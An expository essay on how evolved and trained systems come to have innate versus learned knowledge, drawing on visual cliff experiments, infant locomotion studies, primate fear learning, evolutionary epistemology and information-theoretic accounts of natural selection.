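# Innate and learned knowledge in evolved and trained machines, and how it gets in

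## How can a system know about a danger it has never met?

Innate knowledge is what an animal or a machine can act on before it has any relevant experience of its own, and learned knowledge is what it can act on because of its own experience. The distinction is ancient, and it was central to the dispute between rationalists, who held that the mind supplies some knowledge from its own nature, and empiricists, who traced all knowledge to the senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), most new accounts of the distinction from the mid-nineteenth century onward drew on the sciences of mind and behaviour. Artificial neural networks have since added new cases, because after training they can act on facts that no programmer wrote down.

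Some young animals stop at the edge of a drop although they have never fallen. The obvious explanation is that animals that walked over edges left fewer descendants than animals that stopped. Yet nothing in the line of descent need ever have held a description of the danger. The animals that fell left no record of what killed them, and many of the survivors may never have gone near an edge. Genes can't sense a cliff either, since they are stretches of DNA that affect which proteins a cell makes and when.

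Knowledge in this sense requires neither words nor awareness. *Without Miracles* (Cziko, 1995), a book on how organisms come to fit their surroundings, uses the spider as its first example. The spider's venom suits the physiology of its prey, and its web suits the space it hangs in. In some species, the male brings the female a fly wrapped in silk and so mates with her without being eaten. He can't have learned to do this from being eaten, because he wouldn't have survived. Cziko counts such fits as built-in knowledge, which he distinguishes from conscious reflection.

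### Selection, training and channels

An organism's genome is all the DNA it inherits, which its cells use to build and run its body. Fitness is the average number of offspring that organisms with a given inherited trait leave. Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants with higher fitness become more common over generations. The variants come from the recombination of the parents' genes and from mutations, which are random copying errors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes the standard view, in which the organism has no influence on which variants it gets and the environment only removes the ones that do badly.

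A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Training changes the weights. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the network's error, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely.

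An outer process, such as natural selection or an engineer's automated search over network designs, shapes a system before the system starts to learn. An inner process is the learning the system then does from its own experience. Both have shaped a goat by the time it is grown.

A fact about the world can get into a system only through a channel, meaning any physical route by which a difference in the world makes a difference in the system. One can test for a channel by asking whether the system would have been different if the world had been. If a goat's ancestors had lived on an endless plain, stopping at edges would have given them no advantage, and the goat's genome might well be different. Deaths among the goat's ancestors are therefore a channel, even though nobody sent a message.

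The signal in an explicit channel describes the fact, as a label, a sentence or a sensor reading does. A notice on a path that reads "cliff ahead" is one example. An outcome signal, such as survival or a reward, shows only how well things went. Dying from a fall and dying from a poisonous berry reduce an animal's descendants in the same way, so the number of descendants doesn't show which one killed it. Similarly, a robot trained in a simulator may get the same low score for driving off a ledge as for running out of time.

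The difference can be measured in bits. One bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. A notice that singles out one hazard from 1,024 equally likely ones carries ten bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. A result of only "lived" or "died" can carry at most one bit.

The puzzle of the cliff raises three questions: how knowledge of a danger enters a system when the signal never describes that danger, how much can enter this way when each outcome carries so little information, and in what form the system keeps it. An animal that halts at an edge might have a reflex tied to a visual pattern, a fear of heights, or a readiness to learn about drops from very little experience. It might also have a world model, an internal structure from which it can work out what its actions would lead to. All of these would stop it at the same spot, so we can't tell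 which one it has just by seeing it stop.

### Four senses of "innate"

Much of the disagreement over inborn knowledge comes from the word "innate". Writers call a trait innate because it is present at birth, because the animal did not learn it, because it is typical of the species, or because it develops reliably under a wide range of conditions. People tend to assume that a trait with one of these properties has the others.

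Knowledge can be present at birth and still be learned. Research suggests that a fetus begins to pick out its mother's voice in the womb, so a newborn already recognizes it. What the newborn knows is not typical of the species, since each baby knows a different voice. The recognition should also be easy to disturb, because a fetus that mostly heard someone else would presumably come to know that person's voice. Speech is nearly the reverse. Babies have to learn words after birth, yet almost all children end up speaking, under very different kinds of upbringing.

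Psychologists usually contrast "innate" with "learned", while biologists contrast it with "acquired". *Innateness*, a philosophical survey of the concept, points out that these contrasts divide traits differently. A scratch, for example, is acquired but not learned. A language would also be acquired without learning if people could get it by swallowing a pill, an example the survey credits to the philosopher Elliott Sober.

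Defining innate knowledge as knowledge that doesn't depend on experience of the matter avoids some of this difficulty. A newborn's recognition of a voice then counts as learned, even though it is present at birth. A wariness of drops that appeared only at six months would count as innate if no experience of drops had contributed to it. That is hard to check, because an animal that has walked about for six months has had a lot of experience, some of which may be relevant to drops without involving a fall. Machines add a further difficulty because a trained network has no birth, so anyone who calls part of its knowledge innate has to say which stage of its making counts as birth.

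### Knowledge older than the individual

Plato held that some ideas owe nothing to experience and explained them by the soul's existence before birth. Charles Darwin proposed an amendment in a private notebook: "read monkeys for preexistence". *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2005), which uses that note as its epigraph, describes natural selection as a second source of knowledge, one that does not depend on an individual's experience. Tooby and colleagues argue that a mutation which makes a brain reliably develop a useful belief or category gives its bearer an advantage over a rival that starts blank, because the blank rival has to consider an unlimited range of possibilities. They add that many species develop knowledge that the stimuli available to them either lack or do not uniquely imply. This is a good case that natural selection can supply knowledge,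 but how much it has supplied is a separate question, on which they are arguing against what they describe as the majority view, that general-purpose learning accounts for nearly all knowledge.

The fullest early statement of the evolutionary answer came from Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the study of how animals behave in their natural settings. He started from Immanuel Kant, who had argued that the mind uses space, time and causality to give experience its form, rather than learning them from experience. Kant called them a priori, meaning prior to experience, and held that they reveal nothing about things as they are in themselves. In his 1941 paper *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology*, Lorenz accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

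Lorenz compared the brain to a horse's hoof. The hoof suits the ground of the steppe before the foal is born, and a fish's fin suits the water before the fish hatches, because they evolved there. The brain also evolved, so its ways of ordering the world should fit the world for the same reason. As evidence that the environment shapes the organ and not the reverse, Lorenz noted that fishes, reptiles, birds, mammals and cephalopods independently evolved similar fins, and that they had the water in common.

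The usual formula for this position is "ontogenetically a priori and phylogenetically a posteriori", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. It means that the knowledge comes before experience in the development of the individual, but after it in the history of the species. The second half can mislead because it suggests that a species has experiences and remembers them, much as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that parents pass on what they acquire in life. Lorenz rejected that reading outright. He thought that the mind's fit to the world, like a fin's fit to water, did not come from earlier experience. The species acquired it without any member having to learn it and pass it on.

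Such knowledge can be wrong. Lorenz called inborn forms of thought "inherited working hypotheses" and compared them to the coarse dots of a newspaper photograph, which are good enough at reading distance but useless under a magnifying glass. His best example is the water shrew. It learns its paths by rote, sniffing and feeling its way until it can run them fast, and then it keeps to every bend, even where two stretches of the path lie close together. A rat soon finds the short cut. Both animals cope with the same space by different means. In the classic experiments on cliff avoidance, an animal that refuses to step onto strong glass over a drop is acting on a working hypothesis that is false in that spot.

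A hoof fits the ground by its shape, whether or not the horse perceives anything, but stopping at an edge requires an eye that registers depth and a connection from the eye to the legs. The comparison with the hoof explains why such machinery, once it exists, would suit a world with cliffs, but not how a genome builds it. The biologist Richard Lewontin objected to the idea that organisms fit themselves to a world that exists independently of them, since they also choose and alter their surroundings, as beavers do with dams. This objection has less force for cliffs than for ponds, because goats have some control over whether they live near a cliff but can't change what happens if they walk off it.

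Donald Campbell, who introduced the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974, went further than Lorenz by treating evolution itself as a process that gains knowledge. In his scheme of blind variation and selective retention, something produces variants, the world eliminates most of them, and the survivors get copied. "Blind", as the Principia Cybernetica Web explains, means that whatever produces the variants has no foresight about which will succeed. Campbell insisted that "at no stage has there been any transfusion of knowledge from the outside". This is right if it means that genes never receive a description of anything, but information about the world still gets in, because a different world would have left different survivors.

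Campbell also explained how later mechanisms spare an animal the harm that comes with earlier ones. A creature without eyes finds obstacles by bumping into them, while vision lets an animal detect them before contact. Campbell called such a substitute a vicarious selector, because it selects among the animal's possible movements in place of the environment. At a cliff edge, vision can save an animal's life by letting it detect the drop without falling.

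Some inherited mechanisms can cope with dangers that no ancestor met. Cziko relates that, early in the twentieth century, Karl Landsteiner found that the immune system can make antibodies against artificially synthesized substances, which neither the animal nor its ancestors had encountered. The genome cannot have contained a specific antibody design for each of them. The animal inherits a way of producing very many different antibodies and multiplying the cells whose antibodies bind. This process also works by variation and selection, but it happens inside one body within days.

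Campbell claimed that a process of this kind lies behind every genuine increase in knowledge. Cziko concedes in *Without Miracles* that a strong enough version of the claim may be true by definition, but he thinks it can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute. Gradient descent looks like a counterexample, since it calculates the direction of each change to the weights instead of trying changes at random. A defender of Campbell could answer that people arrived at the method itself by trial and error. That may be so, but this reply defends the claim by applying it to the invention of the method, and it explains little about how the trained network came by what it knows.

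Lorenz and Campbell also disagreed about whether instinct and learning are separate. According to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, the young Lorenz split behaviour into innate and learned components, with no transitions between them, and held that experience does not modify the innate ones. Campbell thought the distinction was false because learning tunes every instinct and all learning relies on inborn mechanisms. Both can be partly right about the cliff, since a goat may be wary of a drop without having learned to be, but still need practice to judge which ledges it can jump.

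Late in life, in a 1995 paper, Campbell stopped calling every adaptation knowledge and reserved the word for vicarious selectors. On this narrower usage, a hoof does not count as knowledge of the steppe, but an eye that detects a drop in time to stop the legs does supply knowledge of the drop. Christensen and Hooker (1999), in *The Organization of Knowledge*, argue that Campbell never explained what makes a vicarious selector stand for the thing it replaces. In their view, the explanation has to come from how the selector regulates the animal's behaviour and internal state, not from its history of selection.

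## Is the avoidance of cliffs inborn in animals and infants?

To find out whether an animal's avoidance of cliffs is innate, an experimenter has to control what the animal has seen. In 1934, Karl Lashley and J. T. Russell raised rats in the dark, then had them jump from a stand to a platform across an adjustable gap. Karen Adolph's *Specificity of Learning* (2000) reports that the rats matched the force of their jumps to the distance. This suggested that rats can see depth without any visual experience. But Lashley and Russell had to train the rats to jump, and did so in the light, so the rats might have learned to judge distance then.

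### The visual cliff

Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, psychologists at Cornell University, devised a test that needed no training. Rodkey's *A brief history of Eleanor Gibson's visual cliff research* shows that this "visual cliff" began as a way to get more use out of some dark-reared rats, although textbooks usually present it as an experiment on babies. The first version was a sheet of glass held above the floor, with checked wallpaper 3 inches (8 cm) below it on one side and 53 inches (135 cm) below it on the other. The experimenters put each rat on a low board that ran down the middle and watched for five minutes to see which way it stepped off.

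The dark-reared rats consistently chose the shallow side, just as rats reared in the light did. The experimenters had expected them to wander onto both sides and suspected that a draught or a smell was responsible, so they put wallpaper directly under the glass on the deep side as well. The rats then explored both sides, so the visible depth was probably the reason for their earlier choice.

Chicks less than a day old avoided the deep side completely, and so did newborn goats and lambs. When Gibson placed a kid or lamb on the deep side, it froze or refused to put its feet down. The goats never became comfortable there, although the glass held them every time. Turtles were less consistent; three-quarters of the aquatic turtles preferred the shallow side, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

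The 36 babies in the first human experiment were between six and fourteen months old. Each mother called her baby from beyond the shallow side and beyond the deep side. Nine babies never left the board. The other 27 all crawled over the shallow side, and only three also crawled onto the glass over the deep side. Some babies patted the glass and still refused to cross it.

According to the summary of Gibson and Walk's *The "Visual Cliff"* (Scientific American, 1960), all species tested by then seemed to perceive and avoid a sharp drop as soon as they could move about. Chicks and goats can move about within a day or so, which leaves them very little time to learn about drops. Only babies who could already crawl could take part, and they had been looking at the world for at least half a year. The results for chicks and goats are therefore much better evidence of innate knowledge than the results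 for babies.

Dark rearing doesn't affect all species alike. Adolph and Schmuckler note in *How we know what babies know* that dark-reared kittens repeatedly walked onto the deep side when Walk and Gibson tested them in the light. Rats, unlike kittens, seem to avoid the deep side without prior visual experience.

Walk later found that babies who can tell two depths apart may still cross the deeper one. In *Two types of depth discrimination by the human infant* (Walk, 1969), mothers called either from the end of the centre board, which their babies could reach over either side, or from beyond the deep side, to coax the babies across it. With the pattern 10 inches (25 cm) below the glass, 93% of the babies who had a free choice took the shallow side. Yet 65% of the babies under ten months old crossed the deep side when their mothers called from beyond it, compared with 21% of the older babies.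 At 40 inches (about a metre), fewer than one in ten of either group crossed. Walk thought that the younger babies were less sensitive to visual motion. It's also possible that they saw the drop well enough to prefer the other side, but didn't yet treat 25 cm as too deep to cross.

Gibson's own view is disputed. Adolph and Schmuckler, both her former doctoral students, say that she first concluded that avoidance of the deep side was innate, but came to believe by the 2000s that animals learn it. Rodkey reads Gibson and Walk's 1960 article as claiming only that animals can perceive depth by the time they can move around adequately, which leaves open how they come to do so.

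### Babies who crawl into gaps

The glass on a visual cliff protects babies from falling, but it also makes a drop that looks dangerous feel safe. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, point out that babies soon discover they can cross the glass, so researchers can use only one trial per baby. The glass also hides babies' mistakes. In a well-known experiment, none of 17 one-year-olds crossed a 30 cm visual cliff while their mothers made fearful faces, and the researchers counted all of them as avoiding the drop. But 11 of the 17 had gone over the brink before they turned back, and would have fallen without the glass.

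In *Specificity of Learning*, Adolph put 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap with no glass over it. The gap was 76 cm deep and up to 90 cm wide, with a toy on the far side and an experimenter ready to catch them. Each baby faced the gap both sitting and crawling. On average, the babies had 104 days of experience sitting and 45 days crawling. Adolph first found the widest gap each baby could manage in each posture, which averaged about 27 cm for sitting and 10 cm for crawling. She then tried wider gaps.

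When the gap was too wide for them, the babies fell on 19% of trials while sitting and on 61% while crawling. Six of the 19 tried to crawl across every gap, even the 90 cm one, though they judged gaps well while sitting. After a baby's first fall at a given width, the experimenter offered the same gap again, and the baby tried to cross it on 88% of these repeats. A second experiment with 17 babies and an improved apparatus gave the same pattern.

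Adolph argues that a baby who feared heights, or who knew that a body can't rest on empty air, would have held back in both postures. The babies' caution when sitting also counts against the explanation that they had come to trust the experimenter to catch them or took the whole thing as a game, since either should have made them reckless in both postures.

Her explanation is that babies learn to balance separately in each posture. A baby stays upright only while its body sways within certain limits, which depend on its strength and on the surface beneath it. The body pivots at the hips in sitting, the wrists in crawling and the ankles in walking. Each posture also uses different muscles and gives a different view of the ground. So a baby who has learned the limits for sitting still has to learn them for crawling.

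Adolph had seen the same thing earlier on slopes. New crawlers plunged headfirst down slopes that were far too steep, and over several weeks they learned to slide down or stay at the top. When these babies began to walk, they tried to walk down slopes they had recently refused to crawl down, and they learned no faster the second time. Babies who had never practised on the laboratory slopes did about as well as those who had. Both groups had ordinary practice at keeping their balance on safe, flat ground.

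A cliff ends abruptly, unlike a slope, and has nothing on the far side to reach, unlike a gap. Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, tested babies on a real drop, again without glass, that was adjustable from 0 to 90 cm, which is taller than the babies. The 16 experienced crawlers and 17 novice walkers were all twelve months old. The crawlers refused to go over drops that were too high for them, but the walkers stepped over the edge repeatedly. They did so in 50% of trials at 90 cm, according to Karasik and colleagues. Because the two groups were the same age, age alone can't explain the difference. The walkers' earlier practice at crawling also hadn't made them careful on their feet.

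A third group, 18 experienced walkers aged eighteen months, refused to walk over risky drops but often got down them in other ways, such as backing down feet first. They did this on 41% of trials even at 90 cm. It's hard to see why they would have done so if the drop itself had frightened them. In a separate experiment with bridges over drops, summarized by the British Psychological Society (BPS), Kretch and Adolph found that toddlers responded to how likely they were to fall and not to how far they would fall. Longer falls are more likely to kill, so one might have expected an inborn fear of heights to respond to the height of the drop.

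### Wariness that comes with crawling

Joseph Campos and his colleagues also reject the idea that babies have an inborn fear of heights, but they think that moving around makes babies truly wary of heights and doesn't just improve their judgement. In one of their experiments, which Adolph describes, all the babies were around eight months old, and 35% of those with about 11 days of crawling experience avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, compared with 65% of those with about 41 days. Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian (1992), in *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, add that babies who had moved around in a wheeled walker were also wary, and that a baby with an orthopaedic disability showed no wariness while he couldn't move about.

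These findings don't quite rule out an inborn wariness that appears late, as teeth do, because babies who crawl early may also mature early in other ways. To rule that out, researchers have to decide which babies get to move. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which Audun Dahl and colleagues did this. They gave powered carts to some babies who couldn't yet crawl and compared them with babies who had no cart. The cart moved forward when the baby pulled a joystick. The researchers then lowered each baby towards the deep and shallow sides of a visual cliff. Heart rate differed more between the two sides in the babies who had driven the cart.

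Anderson and colleagues explain this by visual proprioception, the sense of one's own movement that comes from the way the scene flows past the eyes. A carried baby may be looking in a different direction from the one it is moving in, so it learns little about its own motion from the flow. When a baby moves by itself, it mostly looks straight ahead. The scene at the edges of its view then streams backwards, and it comes to rely on this flow for balance. At a drop-off, the nearest visible surface is suddenly far away and the flow almost disappears, while the baby's inner ears and muscles still register movement. On this account, the baby becomes wary because it has lost information it relied on.

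To measure how much a baby relies on this flow, researchers seat it in a small room with sliding side walls and record how far its body sways with them. The more newly crawling babies swayed with the walls, the more likely they were to avoid the deep side of the visual cliff. In the cart experiment, the babies who had driven the cart showed a stronger heart-rate response to the deep side only insofar as they also swayed more. Some preliminary evidence also comes from a corridor built across the deep side. Experienced crawlers crossed it more often when its walls were patterned, which restores some of the flow, than when they were plain.

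This theory explains why moving about makes babies wary even if they have never had a bad fall, and why adults describe heights as dizzying. It doesn't readily explain why a baby would avoid a gap while sitting and then crawl into it in the same session. A defender could answer that the flow differs between the two postures, but that would concede much of Adolph's claim that learning is specific to each posture. Adolph's theory explains the gap experiments well, as well as the toddlers who backed down the drops. It has trouble explaining the cart results. Driving the cart gave the babies no practice at balancing on hands and knees, and they had nothing to judge when an experimenter lowered them over a drop, yet their heart rates still changed.

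That response was not necessarily fear. Child and Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution* summarizes a stricter standard for fear, which the psychologist Vanessa LoBue proposed with Adolph. It requires a negative emotional reaction and at least one other sign, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat, and the response must grow with the threat. A change in heart rate alone doesn't meet this standard.

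Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the tests. Adolph lets babies decide whether to cross, while Dahl lowered them over the drop. Gibson and Walk's young goats and lambs froze when someone put them on the deep side but, as Adolph and Schmuckler point out, calmly peered over its edge when they could choose for themselves. Human babies also spend most of their time near the brink, with neutral or happy faces, whether or not they cross. An animal may therefore avoid a drop without being frightened by it, and still become frightened if it sees nothing under its feet.

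Many people do come to fear heights later. *Acrophobia and visual height intolerance* cites a survey of children aged eight to ten in which 34% had some fear or intolerance of heights. It had started at about age six on average. The age at which such a fear starts doesn't tell us whether it is innate.

### Snakes and the readiness to learn

The origin of a fear is easier to study with snakes than with cliffs, because a laboratory can raise an animal in normal light without it ever seeing a snake. In 1971, the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution has prepared people to learn some fears much faster than others. His theory of preparedness was meant to explain why phobias of snakes and heights are common while phobias of electric sockets are rare, although sockets are the greater hazard in most homes. But the pattern of phobias is weak evidence by itself, because children also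 hear warnings about snakes from their parents and in stories.

Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues tested the idea on rhesus monkeys in the 1980s. Monkeys that had grown up in the laboratory showed little fear of snakes. After they watched monkeys from the wild react to snakes with terror, most of them quickly became afraid too. Cook and Mineka then edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey appeared to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that saw the snake version came to fear toy snakes, but those that saw the flower version didn't learn to fear flowers. Monkeys also learned to fear a toy crocodile this way, but not a toy rabbit.

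These monkeys had to learn their fear of snakes, but they were already disposed to learn it more easily than a fear of flowers. They also learned it without being harmed, from another monkey's terror. That terror is closer to an explicit channel than a bite is, because it is directed at a particular object and so shows which thing is dangerous.

The monkeys may already have had a tendency to notice snakes. In 2008, LoBue and Judy DeLoache found that young children and adults picked out a photograph of a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes. People of that age have had time to learn about snakes from others, but in 2009 Masahiro Shibasaki and Nobuyuki Kawai reported a similar advantage in laboratory-reared monkeys that had never seen a snake. Fast detection isn't fear, and it may depend on something as simple as a coiled shape. In *Fear in Infancy* (2019), LoBue and Adolph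 dispute the traditional view that babies' first fears, whether innate or learned, are of snakes, spiders, heights and strangers. There is better evidence that attention to snakes is inborn than that fear of them is, which fits the hypothesis that evolution alters attention and perception more than central processes.

Such fears can be learned from parents and still owe something to evolution, contrary to the blog's headline. The monkeys in Cook and Mineka's experiments learned to fear snakes more easily than flowers, which would not be expected if evolution played no part.

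### What the word "innate" leaves unexplained

In 1953, the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published a critique of Lorenz's theory of instinct. He objected that calling a behaviour innate doesn't explain how it develops, and tends to stop people from trying to find out. Raising an animal in isolation can show only that a behaviour doesn't depend on whatever the experimenter took away. Gibson and Walk raised rats in the dark, for example, but the rats still had gravity, a floor to walk on and the feel of their own moving bodies.

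Lehrman's main example came from Zing-Yang Kuo, who had watched chick embryos through windows he made in the eggshells. Kuo thought that pecking, which seems clearly instinctive because chicks do it soon after hatching, develops from movements that begin much earlier. At first the beating heart rocks the embryo's head, and later the head bends when touched. The beak begins to open and close as the head nods, and fluid entering the mouth triggers swallowing. Lehrman thought the hatchling's peck combines movements that developed inside the egg, and that calling it "innate" hides this development.

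Kuo probably gave too much weight to outside stimulation. In the 1960s, Viktor Hamburger and colleagues showed that chick embryos move even when their spinal cords receive no sensory input. Lehrman's logical point still holds, because Hamburger's group had to study development to learn this, and calling the movement "innate" would not have revealed it. Anderson and colleagues draw on a later critic, Gilbert Gottlieb, who rejected the idea that development simply follows a genetic blueprint. In his scheme, experience can produce an ability that would not otherwise appear, speed up one that would appear anyway, or maintain one that already exists. An isolation experiment may not distinguish these roles. If dark-reared kittens walk onto the deep side, they may never have developed the ability to see the drop, or they may have lost it through disuse.

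Lorenz answered in the 1960s that he was asking a different question, which was where the fit between behaviour and world comes from. He argued that nothing that happens inside an egg could inform a chick about grain or cliffs. This is a fair reply, but development still has to be explained. A chick that has never encountered a drop can have innate knowledge of drops even though its ability to use its eyes and legs depends on earlier activity.

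Lehrman's objection also applies to the phrase "knowing the cliff", which covers at least three abilities that can have different origins. One is depth perception. Rats raised in the dark have it, and human babies have it months before they start to avoid drops. Another is a readiness to learn about certain dangers from little or indirect experience. The monkeys had this for snakes, and babies may have something like it for edges, since practice on flat floors is enough to make them careful at their first drop. The evidence that this readiness is inborn is much weaker for babies than for monkeys.

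The last is a judgement of one's own abilities, which human babies learn again for each posture. Inheritance could hardly supply the exact answer, since a drop that is too high for a baby one week may be safe a few weeks later. A goat needs a usable version of all this on its first day. Gibson once had to put a newborn kid down in a hurry while its twin was being born. At the farm manager's suggestion, she stood it on a high camera stand, where it stayed calmly until she came back.

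## How does selection write information about the world into genes?

Any knowledge of drops that a newborn goat inherits came from differences in survival among earlier goats. Those differences changed how common each gene was, and that change is itself the genetic record, so no separate step was needed to translate the deaths into one.

Biologists describe this change with the replicator equation, which gives each type's share of the population in the next generation:

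new frequency = old frequency × fitness ÷ mean fitness

A type becomes more common when its fitness is above the mean for the whole population, so only differences in fitness matter. If a disease killed half the goats that avoid edges and half the goats that don't, it would halve the fitness of both types and the mean, so it wouldn't change either type's share of the population. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used the term "selective deaths" for deaths that do change the shares, because they are more frequent in one type than in another.

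### A population at a cliff

Suppose the animals in a large population reproduce asexually, so offspring have the same genes as their parent. One animal in 1,000 carries a gene variant that makes it avoid cliff edges. Each generation, falls kill 10% of the animals without the variant and none of those with it, and the survivors breed the population back to its old size. Carriers therefore have a fitness of 1, and the others have a fitness of 0.9.

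In a population of 100,000, 100 animals are carriers at the start, and the cliff kills 9,990 of the other 99,900. The carriers make up 100 of the 90,010 survivors, so their share rises from 0.1% to 0.111%. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by the same factor, 1 ÷ 0.9, in every generation. It starts at 1 to 999 and reaches 999 to 1 after about 131 generations.

| Generation | Animals that avoid edges | Mean fitness | Bits gained so far |
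|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.900 | 0 |
| 22 | 1.0% | 0.901 | 3.3 |
| 45 | 10.3% | 0.910 | 6.7 |
| 66 | 51.2% | 0.951 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 97.4% | 0.997 | 9.9 |
| 131 | 99.9% | 0.9999 | 10.0 |

The last column gives the gain in bits, one for each doubling of the carriers' share. A rise from 0.1% to 99.9% is a factor of 999, and log2(999) is about 9.96 bits. The same total follows from the deaths. Since the carriers' fitness is 1, the update rule multiplies their share by 1 ÷ mean fitness in each generation. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the total gain equals the sum over generations of log2(1 ÷ mean fitness). Mean fitness is below 1 only because the cliff kills some animals, so without those deaths the gain would be zero.

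The cliff yields about 0.15 bits in the first generation, when nearly every animal is at risk, and almost none by the end. Two-thirds of the gain comes while the variant is still fairly rare and the survival rate has risen only from 90% to 91%, so a population can acquire most of the information long before it gets most of the survival benefit.

Over the 131 generations, the cliff kills about 6.6 times as many animals as the population contains at any one time, or 660,000 in a population of 100,000. A milder cliff that killed 1% of the non-carriers would need about 1,370 generations, but it would yield the same 9.96 bits with nearly the same number of deaths. Haldane found in 1957 that, in general, the number of selective deaths depends mainly on how rare the variant is at the start, and hardly at all on how strongly selection favours it (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025, *Substitution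 load revisited*).

Selection depends only on whether animals survive, so a gene that made them avoid wind could have spread in the same way if edges were usually windy. In an asexual population, all of the first carriers' other genes would spread too, even those that did nothing.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probabilities of rival hypotheses given new evidence. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times its likelihood, divided by the average likelihood of all the hypotheses. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Harper pointed out in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) that this is the replicator equation with probability in place of frequency and likelihood in place of fitness. Cosma Shalizi independently reached the same result in an appendix to *Dynamics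 of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009).

In the cliff example, the edge-avoiding variant corresponds to a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.001, and each generation to a piece of weak evidence for it. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of carriers to non-carriers. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) describes log-odds as the natural coordinates for the equation. Each generation adds log2(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.152 bits, so the log-odds take about 131 generations to rise from −9.96 to +9.96.

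*Redefining Fitness* (2025) takes the correspondence further and identifies a type's fitness with the likelihood of the environment given that type. On this reading, an animal that avoids edges embodies a hypothesis about its surroundings, and the animal does better the more probable that hypothesis makes its actual surroundings.

Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the replicator equation matches Bayesian updating exactly only if the population is infinite and there is no mutation. The fitness of a type can also depend on how common the other types are, whereas an ordinary likelihood doesn't depend on the probabilities of rival hypotheses. For this reason, *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) treats the replicator equation as more general than Bayesian updating. Shalizi wrote that Bayesian updating "also follows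 the replicator equation", which doesn't imply that populations reason.

*Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) is more dismissive, and calls the analogy "little more than a match of labels". This is fair in one respect, because the analogy can't predict which traits will be fit. But the analogy does give a reason to measure the effect of selection in bits, and it makes one limitation of selection clear. Selection can't spread a variant that no animal has, just as Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero.

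Selection can spread a variant only after mutation has supplied it, so Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution to a series of experiments. When a careless goat has a kid with a mutation that makes it avoid edges, the parent serves as the control and the kid as the treated subject. They share almost all their genes and live on the same mountain. The mutation occurs whether or not it will help, much as a doctor in a trial assigns treatments at random. One pair is weak evidence, since the kid may just be lucky, but the average over many pairs gives the mutation's effect on fitness. Iacovacci works this out only for asexual organisms with one set of genes in an unchanging environment. His account explains how new variants enter the process better than the Bayesian one, which describes how existing variants spread.

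### The price of a bit

The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a general relation between deaths and bits in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic make-up would arise by chance. He showed that selection accumulates this information in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. The bits gained per generation equal the load divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.44 times the load. In the cliff example, the load adds up to about 6.9 over the whole replacement, which gives the same ten bits.

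Kimura put the load at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation, or one bit every three or four generations. He estimated that at that rate, the ancestors of today's higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

The relation is much more secure than the estimate, because Kimura derived the load from a hypothesis rather than measuring it. The hypothesis, in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (Kimura, 1960), was that evolution tends to minimize the total load from harmful mutations and gene replacements. One of his inputs was Haldane's figure of one gene replacement every 300 generations, which assumed that each replacement requires selective deaths totaling about 30 times the population size, and that selection could account for at most about 10% of deaths.

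Later work weakened Haldane's limit. He had compared the average animal with an ideal one that carried every beneficial variant spreading at the time, but such an animal probably wouldn't exist. Warren Ewens instead used the best animal likely to be present, and for variants with a 1% advantage he got a limit of about one replacement every 20 generations. Nei and Felsenstein didn't use an ideal animal. They asked how many surplus offspring a population has to lose, and with Haldane's 10% cap, their models allow one replacement every 97 generations.

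Matheson and colleagues tested the 10% cap using records of 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small plant, in eight growing conditions. In all eight, far more than 10% of deaths contributed to selection, so the cap is too low to be a general maximum. The result doesn't give a new speed limit for evolution, because the plants weren't growing in natural conditions.

### Why weak selection is cheap

In the cliff example, a population ten times as large would suffer ten times as many deaths and still gain only ten bits. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) shows that large populations can do much better if selection on each gene is weak.

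They define information by comparison with neutral evolution, in which no variant affects fitness and frequencies change only through mutation and chance. For each possible outcome, one asks how many times more likely selection makes it and takes the logarithm to base 2. The information is the average of these logarithms over the outcomes that occur under selection:

D = Σ (probability with selection) × log2(probability with selection ÷ probability without it)

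Suppose that, without selection, two variants would be equally likely at a site in the DNA. If selection makes one of them certain, the site holds one bit. If selection only shifts the odds to 60:40, it holds about 0.03 bits. Counting doublings would give ten bits to a useless variant that rose from 0.1% to 100% by luck. The definition used by Hledík and colleagues gives it none, because it was just as likely to rise without selection.

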